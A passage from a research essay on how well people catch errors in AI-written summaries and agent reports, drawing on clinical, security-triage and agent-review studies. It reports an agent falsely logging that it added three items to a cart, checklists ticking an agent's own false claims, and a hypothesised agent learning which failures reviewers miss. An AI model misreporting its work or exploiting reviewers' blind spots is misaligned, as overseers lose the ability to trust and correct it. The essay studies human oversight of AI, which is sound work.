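Agreement between the notes and the sensors on desaturations was just 0.14, where 1 would be perfect, and the confidence interval included zero. The undercount itself probably explains part of that low figure. Even so, a doctor could not safely assume that the babies with the most desaturations in the notes actually had the most, or allow for the undercount as if the notes always contained about a quarter of desaturations.

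*Development of a Web-Based Oxygenation Dashboard for Preterm Neonates* (Poppe, Smorenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for higher numbers, saying that nurses' notes capture 25% to 30% of true desaturations and doctors' notes about 7%. The study's abstract gives 23% for nurses and no figure for doctors, so the 7% is less certain.

The gap is wider in *Simulated kangaroo care in very preterm infants does not reduce physiological instability*, a trial with 23 babies. The clinical notes contained 27 apnoeas, while an algorithm found 1,157 in the recordings. But the typical baby had about two apnoeas in 12 hours, while one had 79. A nurse might sensibly write once that this baby was having frequent apnoeas instead of making 79 entries, and a doctor would lose little information. Brockmann and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the missing alarms would have changed anyone's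 treatment.

In a study by Poppe and colleagues, eleven clinicians on ward rounds rated how short of oxygen each baby was, first in their usual way and then with a dashboard that plotted oxygen levels over up to 24 hours. When they worked in their usual way, 36% of the sources they named were the nurse's report, 32% were the electronic patient record, and only 11% were the bedside monitor.

The dashboard's more complete data often changed how clinicians rated a baby's condition, but rarely the treatment they would have chosen. They gave the same rating in 35% of cases, rated the baby as shorter of oxygen in 38% and less short in 27%. They would have changed the treatment in five of 78 assessments. Some of the changes in rating were probably noise, since the same person rated each baby twice on a ten-point scale, and the study had no independent check on which treatment was right. The designers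 left heart rate off the dashboard to avoid overloading people, although clinicians had asked in interviews to see episodes of slow heart rate.

On a real ward, then, the alternative to a machine's summary is often a colleague's account rather than the full record. The 50% assumed in the formula may be too high a baseline. If nurses noted anomalies no more often than other falls in saturation, *m* would be 0.23, and the overseer would catch about 25% of the anomalies. Nurses presumably note important falls in saturation more often than others, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

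The reply works best for software that reads the sensors. A program like BT-45 starts from all 968 falls and can at least report how many there were. A language model that summarises the nurses' notes cannot include the 745 falls that nobody wrote down. Researchers usually count errors by comparing the summary with the notes, so a summary that matched the notes perfectly would score as complete despite omitting those falls.

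Machines probably also repeat their omissions more consistently than people do. A nurse may fail to write down a sensor fault that a colleague records the next night, whereas BT-45's rule would have omitted it every night, for every baby on the ward. Because the failure was regular, Reiter and colleagues could find it with only three records that called for adjusting the equipment, and a developer could then change the rule. Finding such a gap in a language model would take a similar test, with several records of each type of anomaly, and developers would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

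## Decisions made with language-model summaries in hospitals and operations centres

In July 2026 Duke University's health system opened Scout, a language-model tool that searches and summarises patient records, to 8,306 clinicians' accounts. Yeh, Gao and colleagues counted 80,465 tasks over 11 months, about 40% of them requests for a summary (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). Clinicians are therefore already making decisions using such summaries, some of which contain errors.

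Most trials of these tools measure how long the work takes and how accurate it is on average. Few measure how often people act on an error in the machine's text, although that matters most for oversight.

### Time and accuracy with chart summaries

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries with eight physicians from two Boston hospitals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarised each patient's history of heart failure from earlier notes, following a fixed template. The physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, such as whether the patient had had a heart scan in the past six months. They had only the record for half of the patients, and both the record and the summary for the other half.

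Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, ran a larger trial at Duke with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each person completed ten tasks like those they did at work, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, five with the record alone and five with Scout, which they could ask for whatever they needed. The researchers told them to verify Scout's output. A senior physician in each specialty scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which tasks had been done with Scout.

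| | Verma and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient, record alone | 10.30 minutes | 9.67 minutes |
| Time per patient, with the model | 9.45 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Accuracy, record alone | 88.1% | – |
| Accuracy, with the model | 86.7% | 0.20 points higher than with the record |

Only the time saved with Scout was statistically significant. Scout also raised the completeness score by 0.84 points, some evidence that a model can find things people would have missed. Scout may have saved more time partly because it could write answers in the format the task required, whereas the Boston physicians had to find each answer in a fixed summary and enter it themselves.

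In their abstract, Verma and colleagues report a more favourable comparison, of 88.0% accuracy with summaries and 86.4% without. Those figures compare questions physicians chose to answer from the summary with questions they answered from the record. Physicians may have turned to the record for harder questions, so the randomised figures in the table are a fairer test. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but the measured saving was under a minute and could easily be due to chance.

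Checking a model's draft can take as much time as the draft saves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial in which 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited a model's drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute faster than those who wrote their own, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. The doctors who edited drafts took longer on referral letters.

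Neither the Boston trial nor the Scout trial planted errors, and a rare serious error could go unnoticed in their averages. Suppose Scout lowered the accuracy score of one in every 35 pieces of work from 9 to 2 and made no difference to the rest. The average would fall by only 0.2 points, which is the lower limit of the trial's confidence interval (−0.20 to 0.61).

Scout has produced at least one dangerous kind of error. In April 2026, clinicians testing it on discharge summaries found that it sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. According to Yeh and colleagues, the errors looked so plausible that only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot them. A busy doctor reading one summary might have missed them. The team caught the fault before anyone used the summaries for real patients, and instructed the model to copy medication details word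 for word and never calculate a dose.

One result of the Scout trial counts against the worry that people will trust the tool more than they should. Participants rated their own performance about five points worse out of 100 when they used Scout, although the physicians who scored their work rated it no worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more certain of facts they have found themselves.

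### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors reviewed in a simulation. Reviewing a draft reply is similar to using a summary, because the doctor must read a fluent machine-written text and decide whether it is safe to use. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 messages with AI-generated drafts, four of which contained significant errors.

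One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 physicians reviewing four AI-drafted replies missed two thirds of the errors on average, which means they sent on about 53 of a possible 80. At least 13 physicians missed each error, 15 missed a child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

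The two most dangerous errors were omissions, in which the draft did not address warning signs in the patient's message. The physicians also had the message, so they did not need to search a long record to find what was missing. An overseer who receives a summary of a twelve-hour shift would have much more to search.

Supporters of these tools can point out that doctors seem more careful in real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. In the simulation, 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. They may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer.

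Physicians can edit a draft and still miss its errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% changed something else and left the error in. A hospital that judged reviews by whether doctors edited the drafts would count these as careful.

The simulation also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some physicians working without drafts might also have missed the child's ketoacidosis, especially at the end of a long list of messages. Doctors let most of these errors through, but without that comparison we can't tell how many the drafts caused.

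### Security analysts and false reassurance

In security operations centres, analysts sort through alerts and suspicious emails to find real attacks. Microsoft ran the main controlled trials of language-model help with this work, testing its own product, Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), people from outside the company worked through a simulated attack with or without the assistant. Their tasks included summarising the incident and deciding how to respond.

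Microsoft reports large gains from its Security Copilot assistant. In a trial with analysts who were new to the job, those with the assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. The 73% in the title refers to choosing the right steps to repair the damage, the task closest to an oversight decision. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with the assistant were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster at tasks such as working out why someone could not sign in.

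These figures are averages across questions, so they do not show what happened when the assistant was wrong. Microsoft also advertises a 49% higher content score for incident summaries that analysts wrote with the assistant. That score measures how complete the text was, not whether a colleague who read it made a better decision. Independent work is scarcer, but Yusifbayli (2025) studied how well Security Copilot supports analysts during technical investigations for a master's thesis in Tallinn.

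A later Microsoft trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), did plant errors. Each of 167 professional analysts worked through 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious and decided whether each was malicious. One group of 52 had no help. Another group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a file briefly explaining it. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

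The agent made no errors on the original set of emails, so Bono introduced some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. For example, for a malicious email made to look as if it came from Microsoft 365, Bono reused the explanation the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The analysts without help saw the same kinds of email with no verdict.

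| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not malicious (correct) | Left the email alone | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious (wrong) | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious (correct) | Caught the attack | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious (wrong) | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Analysts were much more likely to miss an attack when the agent had called it harmless. Because the trial had a group without help, we can attribute the extra misses to the agent, whereas the study of patient messages did not allow such an attribution. The abstract mentions only that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, so someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the agent's false reassurance had misled analysts.

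For the emails that the agent called harmless, analysts without help caught 83% of attacks and raised false alarms on 35% of harmless emails, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of −0.3. With the agent, they caught 54% and raised false alarms on 14%, for a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a criterion of 0.5. The agent's "harmless" labels hardly affected how well analysts could tell attacks from harmless emails, but made them much less willing to act. These figures are rough because they pool many analysts, each of whom saw only one planted attack of this kind.

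Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much harm a missed attack does. The agent called 20 emails in each queue harmless, and 19 of them were. On average, analysts with the agent raised about four fewer false alarms on those 19 and missed 0.29 more attacks, so they avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra attack they missed. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, and by that standard they did better with the agent. A company that could lose millions of dollars to one stolen password might give missed attacks more weight than that.

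Bono also concludes that analysts should not review these emails at all. Microsoft's product already closes emails that it judges harmless, and Bono argues that reviewing them adds little protection because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But analysts with the agent still caught 54% of the planted attacks, and would have caught none without reviewing those emails. At about 1.8 minutes per email, reviewing the 20 emails took roughly 36 minutes and caught about half an attack on average, which is a little over an hour per attack caught. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but the totals fit only minutes.) That seems a reasonable use of time when one in 20 such verdicts is wrong, but it would be a poor one if only one in 1,000 were.

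The trial's headline figure, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assumes that they skip the emails the agent labels harmless and that the agent makes no errors. When Bono assumed that the agent caught 80% of attacks and that one email in five was malicious, the figure fell to 3.1. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the agent's users, but without verdicts or explanations. By comparing the groups, Bono estimated that the verdicts and explanations accounted for about 17% of the gain in both cases. The other 83% came from skipping the harmless emails, which requires the agent to sort emails but not to write prose.

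Bono also concludes that the gain in speed did not reduce protection. With the less accurate agent, analysts would have caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for those working alone. Adjusting for experience reduced the gap to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a loss of a few points, so the result does not rule out a reduction in protection.

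The agent gave both a verdict and an explanation, but analysts had to open a separate file to read the explanation, so the verdict may have caused most of the effect. A summary that only described an email would probably mislead people less, though a description can also reassure them.

### How often professionals open the record

Supporters of summaries can reply that experienced professionals know which facts matter and check those. They can add that a reader who saves four minutes with a summary can use that time to read the record. If both points are true, a summary with occasional errors could still leave the overseer better off.

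The Boston trial provides the best evidence on how often readers check a summary against the record, because physicians marked which source they had used for each answer. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions and consulted the record for the rest. They relied on the summary alone for about 83% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of questions about reasons a patient should not take an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to accept a fact stated in a summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record.

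That supports the first part of the reply, since the physicians were most sceptical where an omission could do the most harm. But they knew what to look for because they had a list of 19 questions, which an overseer on a ward or in an operations centre rarely has. Without such a list, a doctor who does not think to ask whether a patient has ever reacted badly to a drug is unlikely to notice that the summary leaves this out, and so has no reason to open the record.

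These rates can replace the guess in the earlier formula for catching an anomaly, which assumed that readers open the record 10% of the time when a summary leaves something out. At 30.5%, with the other assumptions unchanged, readers would catch about 23% of the type of anomaly that summaries usually omit, up from 13.5%. If they opened the record as often as the physicians did for ACE inhibitors, they would catch about 42%. Both figures are below the 50% assumed for someone who works from the record alone.

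The second part of the reply has less support. In the Boston trial, physicians finished faster when they answered more questions from the summary alone, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between physicians. The researchers did not randomly assign how much physicians checked the record, so easier patients may explain some of the pattern. Still, physicians seem to have saved time largely by not opening the record. If so, checking it would use up most of the time they saved.

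With the agent, Bono's analysts took about the same total time but spent about 50% longer on each malicious email. They also seemed to spend less time on harmless ones, though that difference could be due to chance. This shift made sense for most attacks. But the agent had labelled the planted attacks they missed as harmless, which encouraged them to look less closely. A summary could similarly lead a nurse to spend the time it saved on the problems it mentioned and never get to the one it left out.

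Nobody seems to have published how often people check summaries in daily use. Scout attaches a citation to every claim, and clicking it opens the source passage. The system logs each use of a saved prompt with the response, citations, cost and user feedback, but the usage figures from Yeh and colleagues do not include how often people opened a citation. Counting opened citations would be an unusually easy way to learn whether professionals check what they read. The count would also matter for safety at Duke, where users can save their own prompts without further review as long as they check the output each time. Only two of 752 saved prompts had completed approval for use across the health system.

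User feedback cannot replace that count. In the first three months of Scout's pilot, people rated only 277 of 6,641 responses, or 4.2%. A low number of complaints could mean few errors, or that few people looked for them.

Stanford Medicine also relies on users to check the output of ChatEHR, its tool for asking questions about patient records. Clinicians must watch a training video that stresses this need before they can use it. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report that summaries were the most common request and that an automated check found an average of 2.3 unsupported or contradicted statements in each. The true figure may be lower, since a similar check at Duke was wrong about 11 of the 17 statements it flagged. Even so, a clinician who reads several summaries a day without opening the record will probably accept some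 errors.

Readers who open the record may still miss what the summary left out. In a small study reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, who were also co-authors of the paper, compared summaries with their sources, looking specifically for important sentences that the summaries had omitted. They found about 50% of these sentences unaided. With software that flagged likely omissions, they covered 79%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the score appears to count a sentence as covered if the software displayed it, whether or not the clinician agreed.

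People can correct a text much better when they know what it should contain. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. A doctor who has just dictated a note or spoken to the patient can check the text against memory, which most readers of a summary can't do. Even in these notes, according to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

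Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were categories rather than prose, and the review found no direct test of whether fluent text makes this problem worse.

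### Fields without a planted-error trial

Studies of patient messaging and phishing triage have measured how often professionals let a machine's errors through, but only the phishing trial compared them with people working unaided. The best trials of chart summaries measured only time and average accuracy. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that rigorous, patient-centred evidence remains scarce.

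A small change to the Boston design would fill this gap. Researchers could remove one important fact from some summaries and alter another, then ask about those facts and compare the answers of physicians who had the summaries with those of physicians who had only the record. Planting errors might not even be necessary, because Verma and colleagues wrote a full answer key for every patient and could use it to check which answers the original summaries got wrong and how often physicians repeated those mistakes.

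There is less evidence from intensive care and shift handovers, where the monitoring data is most like the data BT-45 summarised. No published trial appears to have given staff a current language model's summary of a baby's or an adult's readings and measured what they did next. A trial could fill this gap by repeating the 2010 neonatal experiment with a new model in place of BT-45, adding a group that sees both the summary and the graphs, and including some records in which the summary leaves out the decisive event.

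There also seem to be no controlled studies of how language-model summaries affect decisions by engineers who handle computer outages or by operators in power plants, factories and rail control rooms. Researchers could have engineers diagnose a past outage from either its logs and dashboards or a generated timeline, with some timelines omitting the change that caused the fault. They could have control-room operators take over a simulated shift with either the alarm log or a written handover that omits one alarm. Both studies would need to include quiet periods, because shutting down a healthy plant is also a costly mistake.

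## How well people catch errors when reviewing AI agents

In most of the hospital and security studies, overseers read a machine's account of something other than its own work, such as a baby or an email. An AI agent usually reports on its own work. People reviewing an agent also have some advantages over a nurse reading a shift summary. They normally set the task, so they know roughly what they wanted, and they can open the trace of the agent's steps at any time. Results from hospital wards may therefore not apply to agents. A few researchers have directly tested how well people review agents, mostly in small studies.

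### What a reviewer sees

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system whose agent can use a web browser, run code and edit files. One side of its screen shows text giving the task, the agent's plan and, under each step, a description of every action the agent took. Collapsing a step replaces these descriptions with a short summary. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works, and screenshots afterwards. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it adds a final answer with a summary of how it got there.

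The reviewer gets prose at several levels of detail, all written by the system under review. The screenshots are the closest thing to raw monitoring data because the agent does not compose them.

People find it hard to follow an agent's written plan and its live actions at the same time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their users, found that showing the two on a split screen forced people to divide their attention. Many reviewers look mainly at the end result, which in coding work is often the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that this message mentioned only about one action in eleven in the sessions it analysed.

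### Mistakes in everyday web tasks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once, because people often want to do something else while an agent works. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made errors.

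One task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, and one of nine completed attempts went wrong. Another was to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts went wrong. The third was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this but still did not find the right answer, so the result does not show that ten people overlooked an error. It measures how well people and the agent did together, and the study had no group that did the sums without an agent.

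The one failed pizza order involved a clear fabrication. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. This case shows that a reader may accept a false statement even when the evidence against it is in the next panel, though a single case can't show how common this is.

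In most of the wrong attempts at the recipe task, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. The missing recipes were therefore not in the agent's trace, and even a perfectly accurate summary of the trace would have left them out. On the neonatal ward, by contrast, the sensors recorded the faulty readings whether or not BT-45 mentioned them. An agent's trace mostly records what the agent did and saw, so a reviewer who wants to know what it failed to look at may have to visit the website.

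Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it". Others found the text and screenshots so long and repetitive that they had trouble following them again after working on something else.

### Flowcharts, cited prose and lists of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a prose passage that gave the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of the process, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The third replaced the process with a list of the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. Below that, it listed the agent's assumptions, for instance that the buyer of a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

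The researchers made all three displays by hand from real runs of the agent, which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. If the trace contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the list showed that requirement as met. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display, and could open the full trace.

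| | Flowchart | Cited prose | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Times participants opened the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The percentages on wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst displays differed by only six judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the list's errors may have been easier to catch. People using the list spent over two minutes longer on each answer than people using the other displays, and they opened the full trace more often. The list may have prompted this extra checking, or its tasks may have required it.

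Cited prose is the display most like the summaries in the clinical studies. Reviewers judged wrong answers more accurately with it than with the flowchart, but right answers slightly less accurately, so they may just have been more inclined to reject answers. Only 12 judgements of right answers were made per display, which is too few to tell.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One described the process as "quite reasonable" and close to what they would have done. But an agent can choose a sensible plan and still misread a price while carrying it out. Similarly, in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, doctors were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if the observations supporting it were accurate.

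Participants liked the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant also preferred the third display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two displays gave an impression of confidence. A practical way to deal with omissions is for a summary to state which searches failed and which choices the agent made without asking, although it can't list what its writer never thought of.

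### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study was a fairer comparison because the researchers balanced the tasks between the displays. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace and four with an improved version that added requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside it, and clicking on one took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The agent now used GPT-5, a 2025 model, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web.

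| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper does not report the counts in the first two rows, but they can be calculated from its averages. By these counts, people caught no more errors with the checklist than without it, and their accuracy rose because they raised two fewer false alarms.

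Confidence changed more. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the changes as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects measured on different scales. It includes a correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here *N* is the total number of ratings and *s* is their typical spread within each condition. People wrongly accepted an answer 11 times with each display, so *N* is 22. Their average confidence in those answers was 1.18 points higher with the checklist, and the spread was about 1.34 points, which gives a *g* of 0.85. By the usual rule of thumb, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

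The 95% confidence interval around this figure runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the checklist may have made people much more confident in their mistakes or had almost no effect. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 22 ratings as if each came from a different person, when only 12 people took part. The estimate for overall accuracy is 0.18, with an interval running from a moderate loss (−0.52) to a large gain (0.94). The paper also reports that people found errors faster with the checklist (*g* = −0.65), but that interval includes zero too.

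With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have caught some errors by sending hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the checklist, people were about equally sure in both cases. If this change in confidence is real, that safeguard would no longer work.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks falsely reassured reviewers. The ticks reflected the trace's own claims, including the false ones, so a mistaken agent could mark its own work as entirely correct. Similarly, analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed more attacks after the agent had called an email harmless.

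The study doesn't show whether the prose caused reviewers to miss errors, because both displays included the agent's full written trace. No group worked from the screenshots alone or from the final answer alone. Some participants also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. They said they would not do this in everyday use, so reviewers outside the study may well catch fewer than 13 errors in 24.

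### Programmers reviewing an agent's code

In programming, the reviewer can inspect and test the finished product. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people do this well. In the study, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

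One task was to calculate gym members' balances by adding up their charges and subtracting their refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

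The researchers went through the recordings to find where each review had broken down.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but this often meant only rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In about half of the tasks, evidence of a defect never appeared on the screen. So Gaube and colleagues' first condition for successful monitoring, that the relevant cues are available, failed more often than the later conditions of noticing and interpreting them. Only five people had revealing evidence in front of them and failed to understand it.

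This limits how much any account of the agent's work could help. The code was available to read, and an accurate summary of the agent's actions ("wrote the billing function, all checks passed") would have contained nothing suspicious. A summary might have helped if it had included the fact that no check covered refunds. Developers seem to need such a reminder, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

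Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether prose made people more or less likely to find faults, because every participant had the same interface, with the agent's messages beside the code. Their study can show that having the work itself on the screen does not ensure that people find its faults. It did not include people writing the code without an agent, who might have made some of the same mistakes. The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

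#### The effect of a visible failure

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came right after one with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but only briefly.

The idea is plausible but fits the numbers poorly. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that round of tasks caught 39% of silent defects. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The 9% group had only six people, who may have been unusually weak reviewers or had harder tasks, although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

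Feedback may have helped more. Halfway through the session, participants learned which of their first three solutions had been wrong. In the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better aimed at the requirements, but no more frequent. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of this gain.

#### Adding a written explanation

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment in which 86 programmers judged whether assertions written by older OpenAI models were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, and it can act as an automatic test. Some assertions came with no comment, and others came with an English explanation that was accurate, wrong, too strict or incomplete.

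The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations, even accurate ones, did not significantly improve the programmers' accuracy.

Incomplete explanations are the closest match to a summary that leaves something out. For example, one assertion required a list to be sorted and free of duplicates, but the comment mentioned only the sorting. People were right 54% of the time with incomplete explanations and 63% of the time with none, a difference Kaufman and Murali treat as anecdotal. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with accurate ones (p = 0.037). Yet people were significantly more confident with incomplete explanations than with none (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99).

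The programmers could compare each comment with a line or two of code beside it. A reviewer has a harder comparison to make when a summary leaves out one step of a long trace. But the test used small pieces of code, not an agent's work over many steps, so it supports the concern about incomplete prose without showing how large the effect would be in agent reviews.

### The argument that agents erode oversight

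All of these studies lasted a single session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry about the effects over months and years. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails.

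They argue that to judge an agent's work, a person needs to know the subject, pay attention and keep track of what the agent is doing, but that people who hand their work to an agent stop practising it, and newcomers may never learn it. They also say that agents ask for approval so often that people start to approve without reading. Companies may then treat those approvals as a sign of good work and use them to train the next version. The agent would learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

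In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If reviewing depends on programming skill and not on familiarity with agents, then losing that skill should make people worse reviewers. In an interview before the experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

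The evidence for the later steps is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other kinds of automation, research on chatbots and developers' own reports, and they present the training loop as a possibility. Nobody seems to have tested how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after a long period of use. The slogan also combines the loss of skill, which happens because people stop doing the work, with the loss of attention, which happens because reviewing is tedious. Breaks would help with tedium, but only regular practice without the agent would preserve skill.

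Results can improve even if reviewers get worse at catching errors, because agents are also improving. Suppose an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and its reviewer catches 54% of the errors, as in the third Magentic-UI study. About nine errors per 100 tasks get through. If a newer agent gets only 2% wrong and its reviewer, now out of practice, catches just 10% of those errors, about two get through. The organisation would be worse off only if the remaining errors were more than about five times as harmful on average. That could happen if the agent had stopped making trivial mistakes but still occasionally deleted a database, or if it had learned which failures its reviewers never look for.

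Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including having people record their own view before they see the agent's. Under another proposal, an organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers catch. Repeating this every few months would also provide the missing evidence on whether the reviewers' ability was declining. The organisation would have to remove the planted errors before anyone relied on the work, and include enough correct work to count false alarms.

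### Whether better displays can restore it

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that poor tools are to blame. If people approve work without reading the trace because it is unreadable, a clearer display might get them to read it. Recent experiments give this objection some support.

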